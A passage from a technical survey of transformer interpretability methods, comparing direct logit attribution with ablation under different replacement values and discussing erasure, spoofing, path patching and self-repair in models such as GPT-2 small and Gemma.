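LOCOS omits the final normalisation. Leaving out $\sigma$ does not affect the ranking of heads at a single step, because they all share it. Leaving out $\gamma$ is riskier because $\gamma$ multiplies each entry of the stream by a different number, which can change how closely a head's write aligns with the answer's direction.

Ordinary DLA keeps both and errs only by holding $\sigma$ constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error. They subtracted a head's write $c$ from the final stream $r$, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct token:

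$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = u\cdot\mathrm{LN}(r) - u\cdot\mathrm{LN}(r-c).$$

Since no other component responds, this is the head's direct effect when its write is replaced with zero. In the original GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect was 49.07% of the direct effect's average size (95% confidence interval: 29.92% to 66.10%).

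Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing its normalisation layers, one by one, with linear layers that divide by a constant. The error in that copy was necessarily zero, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. A second copy, fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact, had an error of 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone did not remove the error.

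An error of half the effect seems to rule the method out, but its size depends heavily on the metric. Write $d$ for the head's DLA score, $z$ for the logit without the constant $u\cdot\beta$, and $k = \sigma(r)/\sigma(r-c)$ for the ratio of the divisors before and after the removal. The two definitions then give

$$d - \mathrm{DE} = (k-1)(z-d).$$

Suppose removing a head with a score of 0.5 shrinks the divisor by 1%, so that $k \approx 1.01$. If the metric is a raw logit of −80, the direct effect is about 1.31, and DLA misses more than half of it. If the metric is a logit difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the direct effect is 0.47, and DLA is off by 0.03.

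Raw logits have no fixed scale, so they can lie this far from zero. Most of the error is then a shift shared by the whole vocabulary, which cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Baroni and colleagues' 49% error therefore applies to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small, and there is little reason to expect an error of that size in logit differences.

Oskin ran into the same problem when removing units from the released GPT-2. The ratio of the actual drop in raw logits to the predicted drop was negative. Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin between the predicted token and its strongest competitor.

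The formula also shows that a head can have a direct effect even if its DLA score is zero. If the head writes a large vector orthogonal to $v$, it adds nothing to the projection but still increases $\sigma$, which shrinks every logit difference.

### Erasure

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has components writing to it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) identifies heads that do this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

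They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later state $a$ of the stream with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stays near 1 from when the head writes until the end of layer 1. It falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of the original vector in the median case. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the input to these six heads' value matrices, the ratio after layer 2 stayed at 0.91, which shows that most of the erasure is a response to that output.

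When later heads erase what an early head writes, DLA gives the early head and the later heads large scores of opposite sign. Suppose the early head adds 2 to a logit difference and the later heads, responding to its output, subtract 1.8. Both appear among the largest contributors. If the analyst removes the early head, the later heads have nothing to erase, and the logit difference falls by only 0.2.

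Janiak and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30 samples of training text. They scored heads by their contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that responds to the early head. The early head's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.702, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

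Janiak and colleagues also constructed four prompts on which DLA is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L continues with "bottom", ahead of "top" by 1.07 logits. According to DLA, the early head favours "bottom". But when they replaced the head's input with input from unrelated text, its score hardly changed, and the same held for 300 random texts. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the prompt is about. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of the four other heads that scored highest on these prompts.

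Under the usual definition of a direct effect, which holds later components fixed, the early head contributes directly to these predictions, although Janiak and colleagues conclude that it does not. Its DLA score correctly measures what it writes, but does not show that the head used the words of this prompt to choose "bottom". Averaging over prompts with different answers cancels contributions that are constant across prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend this averaging, along with activation patching to capture indirect effects.

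The erasure experiments covered one head in one small model, so they do not show how common erasure is. Oskin's results suggest that what early layers write is generally at risk of being erased. In the model trained for that study, a vector inserted before the second layer retains about a tenth of its direction by the final read-out, compared with up to eight tenths for one inserted in the last third of the network. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also gave high scores to several heads in layer 0 that activation patching did not pick out. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether later components cancel what these heads write or whether other heads make up for the loss of any single one.

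### Credit for the last writer

A write can also matter because later components use it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves out the normalisation and writes the logits as

$$W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a),$$

where $a$ is the head's write and $R(a)$ is everything that the rest of the model computes after it. DLA covers only the first term. A head that supplies information to a later head contributes through the second, and DLA gives the credit to the later head.

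*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses interventions to identify a group of heads, called readers, as the source of the answer. When an intervention flips the class of the correct answer, the margin between the two labels changes by −1.33. The direct contributions of attention in layers 30–35 change by −1.12, those of the readers by only −0.36, and those of the late MLP layers by +0.25. DLA would therefore mostly pick out the late heads that write the answer to the logits, even though the answer comes from the readers.

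Direct logit attribution generally favours late layers. Gema and colleagues point out that fewer components come after a late head to redirect its output, so its direct score tends to be larger whether or not the head does the retrieving. This bias may not explain their whole result, since activation patching also placed most of its top ten heads in the upper layers of both models they checked. Direct scores can also overstate the effect of removing components. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring units, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of their scores, because the remaining units changed their output.

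In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) compared DLA with ablation head by head. They studied mathematical solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculated correctly. Their metric was the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. They ablated each head by setting its output to zero at the position where the model predicts the sign.

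In Phi-4, head 33 of layer 36 had the largest direct score of any head or MLP layer, 2.89 on determinant problems and 3.99 on integration by parts. Ablating it changed the metric by −0.46 on determinant problems and −0.23 on integration by parts. In a repeat run, the changes were +0.01 and −0.04.

In Gemma-3-27B, the late heads had direct scores of about zero, but ablating them still changed the metric on 73 wrong answers to integration problems. Ablating one head in layer 60 lowered it by 0.45, and ablating another raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLP layers. The changes were too small to flip a sign in any of the 73 cases. The near-zero scores may also be unreliable, because Gemma 3 normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and a calculation that skipped this step would get the size of every head's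 contribution wrong.

A high DLA score is evidence that a head writes the answer, because the score measures how many logits the head's output contributes directly towards the correct token on the prompts tested. It does not show that the answer depends on the head, since the model may produce the same answer without it, as Phi-4 did. A head with a score near zero does not write substantially towards the answer, but it may still supply something that later components need.

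## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head, which a direct score cannot show. The result depends on what replaces the head's output, because a transformer has no setting that simply switches a head off.

### The ablation effect and six replacements

Let $w(x)$ be the write of head $h$ on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ the metric in the intact model, and $M(x;\,h\leftarrow a)$ the metric when the head writes $a$ instead. The ablation effect averages the difference over the task's prompts $D$:

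$$\mathrm{AE}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[M(x) - M(x;\,h\leftarrow a)\big].$$

A positive value means that the head helped. When the metric is a loss, analysts reverse the subtraction so that this still holds. The difference measures the head's total effect, because later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. The replacement has to happen before the attention layer combines its heads. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that zeroing a slice of the combined output does not ablate any single head.

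Researchers mainly choose among six values for $a$. In the table, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution, and $\pi(x)$ is a prompt that matches $x$ except for the detail under study.

| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How well does the model do if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{ref}}}[w(x')]$ | How much does performance depend on the way the head's output varies between prompts? |
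| Resample | $w(x')$, with $x'$ drawn independently of $x$ | How well does the model do if the head's output comes from an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $w(\pi(x))$ | How much does performance depend on the head's response to the one detail that differs? |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[w(\pi(x'))]$ | How much does performance depend on the head departing from its average output on the matched prompts? |
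| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathcal{L}(x;\,h\leftarrow a)]$ | How well can the model do with the best fixed output from this head? |

In each row, $a$ stands for one vector per token position.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, relates the first two replacements by splitting a head's output into its reference mean and a deviation that varies with the prompt:

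$$w(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, explain that zero-ablating a head is equivalent to deleting it. Mean-ablating a head is equivalent to replacing it with a constant bias vector.

Head E in the five-head example writes the same thing on every prompt, so its output always equals the mean $\mu$. Its importance is therefore 1 under zero ablation but 0 under mean ablation and resampling. An analyst who plans to delete heads needs the zero-ablation value, while the other two methods are more useful for studying how the model distinguishes Mary from John.

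For a head whose output does vary, the mean-ablation effect depends on the reference prompts. Suppose head D subtracts 1 from the logit of whichever name is correct and doesn't change the logits of other names. Zero-ablating D on the Mary prompt raises the total from 3 to 4, an effect of −1. If 100 names are the correct answer equally often in the reference prompts, D's mean output lowers the "Mary" logit by 0.01, and the mean-ablation effect is −0.99. If "Mary" is the answer to every reference prompt, D's mean output is the same as its output on this prompt, and the effect is 0.

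### Freezing the attention patterns

After an ordinary ablation, later heads can change both where they attend and what they copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* separates these responses with a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs:

1. The analyst runs the intact model and saves the attention weights $A_{ij}$ of every head.
2. The analyst runs the model again with the chosen head's write set to zero, and forces all the other heads to use their saved weights.

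Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the value vectors they take from those positions no longer include the ablated head's contribution. This is possible because a head computes its attention pattern and its output with separate matrices.

Freezing the attention patterns can hide the importance of a head that mainly affects where later heads attend. For example, an induction head finds its target using the output of an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before. Fully ablating the earlier head leaves the induction head unable to find the target. If the patterns are frozen, the induction head still attends to the right token, so the earlier head can appear to do almost nothing.

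*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses the pattern-preserving version for all its ablation results. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appears to come from induction heads. Earlier heads that make induction possible by directing attention have little measured effect in these ablations.

### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that a typical ablation deletes the information a head extracted from the prompt and also inserts a new value that later components may treat as information. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing. The inserted value may fit a different prompt, so that the model responds as if it had received that prompt. It may also conflict with the outputs of other heads, producing a combination that never occurred in training and can make later outputs incoherent. In their view,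 a head's importance should be measured only by the damage from deletion.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. If the component's information were missing, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the analyst inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

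Li and Janson therefore ask how well the model could have done without the component. The analyst may change only the component's output, and the replacement must not depend on the prompt. Many replacements meet both conditions, and all of them remove the same information. If one gives a higher loss than another, the missing information cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson conclude that the right replacement is the one with the lowest loss.

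The proof that their optimal constant achieves this is short. Let $A$ be any replacement, fixed or random, that is independent of the prompt $X$, and let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the head always writes $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(X;\,h\leftarrow a)\big].$$

Because $A$ and $X$ are independent, the average loss with replacement $A$ is $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$. The optimal constant $a^*$ minimises $g$, so $g(a^*)\le g(a)$ for every $a$. Averaging over $A$ gives

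$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big].$$

Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives what Li and Janson call ablation loss gaps, so the optimal gap is never larger than the gap for $A$. The result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, because $w(\pi(x))$ depends on $x$ and may still carry information about it.

The guarantee applies only to the loss and prompts that define $a^*$. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's predictions, so the gap can't be negative. A head like D, which pushes against the correct answer, also gets a positive gap, because removing it moves the predictions away from the original ones. Their gap therefore measures how much a component affects the model's predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

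### Six replacements on the same task

Li and Janson compared the replacements on the IOI task for every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They averaged outputs at each position over 20,000 prompts, then used those averages as the starting point for fitting the optimal constants by gradient descent. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random distinct names.

| Replacement | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
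|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The proof implies that the optimal gap is no larger than the zero, mean and resample gaps, and the experiment shows how much smaller it is. For the median component, the optimal constant, which does not depend on the prompt, gives a gap 89% smaller than zero ablation and 67% smaller than mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, these methods mostly measure the effect of the inserted value on this task.

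The counterfactual row shows why a median alone can mislead. For the median component, the optimal gap is nearly as large as the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for most of that average, and these are probably the components a circuit analyst cares about most.

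The correlations bear more directly on which heads a paper would call important. Zero ablation ranks heads considerably differently from counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.590, while optimal ablation's ranking comes closest. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because a matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, which limits conflict with the rest of the model. But this standard isn't neutral, because every method in the table except zero ablation gives a score at or near zero to a head that writes the same vector on every prompt. Zero ablation may therefore disagree partly because it counts this constant output, which the other methods ignore by design.

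The replacement value also affects how whole circuits are judged. Li and Janson searched automatically for IOI circuits and compared them with the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. The hand-built circuit may therefore leave out less than the first three methods suggest, and its large gap under them may come mostly from misleading replacement values in the components outside it.

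### A reversal in Gemma-2-2B

In an experiment described in an informal 2026 post, the choice between zero and mean ablation changed the conclusion about a head. The author trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which head drove it, the author ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form A B, a short gap, then A again.

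Zero-ablating head 3 of that layer (L12H3) cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. The author had drafted an account of a circuit in which this head drives the feature, and abandoned it after seeing the second result. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%. The two methods agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30%.

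The author attributes this to the model never having received a zero output from the head in training and so reacting unpredictably. But the autoencoder takes the residual stream immediately after layer 12, so only that layer's MLP comes between the head and the feature, which leaves little room for disruption to build up. A simpler possibility is that head 3 writes a nearly constant vector that raises the feature's activation on all these sequences. Zero ablation would remove this boost and mean ablation would keep it. The head would then affect how strongly the feature responds without detecting the repetition.

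The evidence comes from an informal post about one layer of one model. The effect sizes are from a single run, and the author did not try resampling. The experiment measures the activation of a feature, not what the head contributes to the model's predictions. It shows that the two methods can disagree completely about a head, but not how often this happens.

### When zero and mean agree

If a head's mean output is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation insert nearly the same value and should give nearly the same result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this with evidence from individual units, which are much smaller than heads. For each grammatical phenomenon tested, the study selected 1% of each model's units, ablated them, and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair.

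The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models with high correlations have mean activations of around 0.0001 or less, while the means in GPT-2 are often well away from zero. The disagreement that Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small, the standard model for circuit analysis, may therefore be larger than in many newer models.

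Results from Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads that mattered most for a test of grade-school mathematics. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% when five random heads were zero-ablated. The damage from ablating these heads is therefore not an artefact of using zero as the replacement value. But the main experiments all use zero ablation, so the comparison does not show whether mean ablation would have selected the same five heads.

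Li and Subramani, who regard zero as an arbitrary value, repeated their experiments with mean ablation in five models on six tasks. They ablated whole circuits, each consisting of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's prompts. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. But under one of their two scoring methods, the Gemma-2-2B circuits consist almost entirely of MLP layers, with attention heads making up at most 17%. Heads make up between half and three quarters of the corresponding Llama and Qwen circuits, so the result is more informative about heads in those models. Even there, zero and mean ablation can do similar damage when applied to dozens of components at once while the scores of individual heads differ between the two.

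Different replacement values can also agree perfectly because the metric has reached its limit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose worked examples add one to every sum, as in 3 + 3 = 7. With zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt, ablating the heads responsible for the extra one reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0%, and the model returned to ordinary addition 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for the altered task, but scores of 0% and 100% can't show whether one replacement did more damage than another.

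García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation as ways to shrink GPT-2 small while keeping its ability to predict the third letter of an acronym. Their procedure starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time, deleting it permanently if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs with the same threshold gave different models. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving just two attention heads and all the MLP layers.

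The same experiments show that a constant can replace many supposedly important heads. On the IOI task, the pruned models that kept all their MLP layers had 100% accuracy but contained only 57% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the average output of some heads is an adequate substitute for their actual output. The prompts in each task share a fixed format, so the average can still supply general information, such as that a name should come next. A pruned model that relies on these constants might do poorly on prompts in a different format.

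Zero ablation is still a legitimate way to test what happens when a group of heads stops contributing altogether. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it as a deliberately aggressive test and treats a large loss only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. Training a model with dropout, which randomly sets outputs to zero, would make zero a familiar signal that a component is missing. But Li and Janson point out that retraining changes the model under study, and that dropout encourages components to duplicate one another's functions, which makes each harder to interpret.

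Scores that predict the effect of one replacement may also fail to predict the effect of another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods for finding the components that matter most for a model's output, using either values from matched prompts or zero as the replacement. Gradient-based methods that did well with matched-prompt values did much worse with zero.

### The reference distribution

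Two papers that report mean ablation may have inserted quite different values. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses two kinds of mean. To measure performance on tasks with worked examples, it replaces a head's output with its average at the last token over 29 tasks. To measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, at every position it inserts the head's average output on natural text.

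It is reasonable to replace a head's output with its mean over either task prompts or natural text, but the task-prompt mean keeps whatever the head writes on all those tasks. The natural-text mean removes that as well, so a head that signals "this is a list of worked examples" could score near zero with the first mean and high with the second.

Mean ablation also depends on how token positions are averaged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools all positions into one mean for each head, while Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position. Separate means preserve the part of a head's output that depends only on position, which pooling removes. But when prompts differ in length, only one may be long enough to reach a certain position. The mean there is then that prompt's own output, so replacing the output with the mean changes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions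 beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Random draws and matched prompts

Resample ablation always inserts a value that the head has actually produced, but the result depends on which prompt is drawn. A prompt about Susan and Tom may do more damage than one that includes Mary. Averaging over many draws reduces this noise but requires more runs. It does not remove the spoofing, since every draw gives the model information about the wrong prompt.

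*Conditional Co-Ablation*, which compares a head's effect in the intact model with its effect after other heads have been ablated, draws one replacement value per head and uses it in both conditions. This keeps random variation out of the comparison, but each head's score still depends on a single draw. The study also ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by ablating each head alone, using zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian random values. Depending on the replacement, the ranking scored between 0.603 and 0.753 on the study's own measure of quality.

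Counterfactual ablation avoids many conflicts by keeping most of the prompt the same, but someone has to design the matched prompt. For the Mary and John prompt, one option is "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", which changes the names and removes the repetition. Another is "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which changes the names but still repeats the second one. A head that only signals the position of the repeated name would produce much the same output on the original prompt and the second option, so it would score near zero with the second option and might score high with the first.

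Other tasks need their own matched prompts. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt, Li and Janson follow earlier work and change the first year to end in "01", so that any two-digit ending is about equally valid. They argue that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. The method also requires the original and matched prompts to align token by token.

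### Objections to a fitted constant

Optimal ablation doesn't require matched prompts, but it requires a lot of compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains a separate constant for each component for up to 1,000 steps, ending earlier if the held-out loss stops improving.

There are cheaper approximations. Li and Janson show that the ordinary mean is already the best constant if the later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error, provided the way later components respond does not vary with that output. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula for a single unit under a weaker assumption, that the loss is roughly quadratic in the unit's value. If the unit has value $a_s$ on sample $s$, and the loss there has slope $g_s$ and curvature $q_s$, the best constant is

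$$a^* \approx \frac{\sum_s q_s a_s}{\sum_s q_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s q_s}.$$

The first term is an average of the unit's values that gives more weight to samples where the loss has higher curvature. The second corrects for any overall slope. Suppose the unit has values 0 and 4 on two samples, the curvature is three times as large on the first, and the slopes cancel. The best constant is then 1, whereas it would be 2, the mean, if the curvatures were equal. The formula becomes unreliable when the loss is far from quadratic between the original and replacement values.

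A more basic worry is that the fitted constant may be as unusual an input for the rest of the model as zero is. Li and Janson fit it before the output projection, which keeps it within the 64 dimensions that the head can write to, but nothing requires it to resemble an output the head has ever produced. They reply that this resemblance is the wrong test, because the outputs inside a model are so closely related that changing almost any of them creates a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally. They argue that the test should be whether the new value affects later components as misleading information would, and a constant with a low loss evidently has little of this effect.

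This reply works if the loss is low because misleading information is absent. But the loss may also be low because the constant helps the model in a new way. The fit adjusts 64 numbers at each position, and in a circuit test it does this for all the excluded components together. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may bring out mechanisms the model did not use for the task before. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused ways to solve them. That argument is weakest where models do keep spare mechanisms, such as later heads that compensate when an earlier one fails. In such cases, a small optimal gap may mean that the model can do without the head, even though it normally uses it.

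## Why direct attribution and ablation disagree

The Phi-4 head with the largest direct score contributed 2.89 logits towards the sign the model chose, yet ablating it lowered the metric by at most 0.46. Both numbers can be correct, because direct attribution holds every later component fixed, while ablation lets them change in response.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer's computation graph as a causal graph. An analyst can set the outputs of one or more components to chosen values and recompute whatever depends on them. For a single head, these interventions give three effects.

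Let $w$ be the head's write on a prompt and $a$ its replacement. Let $c$ stand for the outputs of all later components, which equal $c_0$ in the intact run and $c_a$ in the run where the head writes $a$. With $M(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the metric that results from a given write and given later outputs,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE} &= M(w, c_0) - M(a, c_a) && \text{(total effect)}\\
\mathrm{DE} &= M(w, c_0) - M(a, c_0) && \text{(direct effect)}\\
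\mathrm{IE} &= M(w, c_0) - M(w, c_a) && \text{(indirect effect)}
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the ablation effect of the previous section. For the direct effect, the analyst changes the head's write but holds every later component's output at its value from the intact run. For the indirect effect, the head keeps its write, and the later components take the outputs they would have had if the head were ablated. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their negative values are positive here.

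Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect. If the later components and the normalisation divisor $\sigma$ stay fixed, the head's own term is the only part of the final sum that changes:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{v\cdot(w-a)}{\sigma} = \mathrm{DLA}(w) - \mathrm{DLA}(a).$$

Under zero ablation, the second term is zero, so the two are equal. When the replacement value comes from another prompt, the second term is usually small because the replacement rarely points towards this prompt's answer. Baroni and colleagues let $\sigma$ change when they computed direct effects, but here the direct effect holds $\sigma$ fixed, and any change in $\sigma$ counts as a later response.

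When $\sigma$ is fixed, the logit is a sum of separate contributions, so $\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \mathrm{IE}$. Ablation measures the total effect and direct attribution measures the direct effect. The two therefore differ by exactly the indirect effect.

### Counting the repair

McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to give the larger number, since removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also break components that depend on it. Often the opposite happens. Later components change their outputs in a way that makes good part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The amount repaired is the direct effect lost minus the total loss:

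$$R = \mathrm{DE} - \mathrm{TE}.$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this definition with the signs reversed. In its example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components have repaired 0.3. In the five-head example, B writes 3, but removing it causes a drop of only 1 because C repairs 2 units when B is missing.

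Head A has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1, so $R=-1$. $R$ is negative because A contributes indirectly through B, which weakens when A is removed, and no repair occurs. Since $R$ is a net figure, it can be zero even when there is repair. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and 0.3 through a later head, but repair offsets 0.3 of the effect of removing it, then DE and TE are both 0.5 and $R$ is zero.

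Even a large $R$ does not identify the mechanism. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy circuits in which a head contributes $u$ and one later component responds to it.

| Circuit | Later component, head intact | Output | Later component, head ablated | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

In both circuits the head has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero. In the first, erasure, the later component cancels the head's contribution in the intact run, and ablating the head also removes the cancellation. In the second, backup, the head's contribution reaches the output uncancelled, and the later component supplies a substitute only after the ablation. An analyst can distinguish the two circuits by comparing the later component's direct contribution before and after ablation. It rises from a negative value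 towards zero under erasure, and from near zero to a positive value under backup.

### Path patching

Direct and indirect effects divide a head's influence into two parts, but the indirect part can take many routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one route at a time, from a sender head to a chosen receiver, such as the query input of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure works as follows:

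1. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and saves the outputs of all heads. For the IOI task, the altered prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones.
2. The analyst runs the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. The MLP layers and normalisations recompute as usual. The analyst records the value that arrives at the receiver.
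3. The analyst runs the original prompt once more, sets the receiver to the recorded value, and lets everything after it recompute. The effect of the route is the intact metric minus the metric in this run.

Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is a direct effect in a looser sense than McGrath and colleagues' definition, because the head's output may still pass through MLP layers. If an MLP layer erases half of what a head writes, path patching will give the head about half its DLA score. Two papers can therefore both report a "direct effect" but differ on whether it includes the responses of the MLP layers and the final normalisation.

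If the receiver is a head in the middle of the model, step 3 lets all later heads respond to its changed output. The method isolates the path up to the receiver but does not prevent self-repair after it.

### Name movers and their backups

On the IOI task, path patching to the final residual stream picked out a few heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) had large positive effects on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend mostly to the indirect object ("Mary") and copy the name they attend to. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, had large negative effects. They attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction of the names they attend to.

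When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three name movers together, the average logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56, even though these heads write the answer. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated and found that the other heads' direct effects on the logits had changed.

| Group | Heads | Direct effect, intact model | Direct effect, name movers ablated |
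|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Large, positive | (ablated) |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Large, negative | Less negative; 10.7 turns positive |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Small | Among the main positive contributors |

*ObserverBench* (2026), which uses these three groups to test methods for predicting the effects of interventions, reproduces the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups.

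The eight backup heads do not all behave alike. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the subject, and one attends to the repeated subject and writes in the opposite direction to that name. Wang and colleagues grouped these heads together because each had an effect above 2% after the knockout and belonged to no other group, a rule they call arbitrary. The heads are also backups only on this task. Rushing and Nanda report that some of them move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated.

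Part of the compensation comes from copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. They found that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. On the Mary prompt, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and 10.7 lowers it again. When the name movers are ablated, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so 10.7 subtracts less, which is the same erasure pattern seen in the toy circuits.

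Copy suppression cannot explain everything that Wang and colleagues saw. If a head merely stopped suppressing "Mary", its contribution to the logit difference would rise to zero, but the contribution of head 10.7 became positive. That head might have begun to suppress "John", which would also raise the logit difference. The increase in the backup heads' contributions needs a separate explanation, because after the knockout those heads add to the logit difference rather than just subtracting less from it.

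Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout was responsible, since it would reward a model for having spare components.

### Whole layers of a larger model

McGrath and colleagues tested the dropout explanation on a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured the centred logit of the model's most likely next token. For each prompt, they computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

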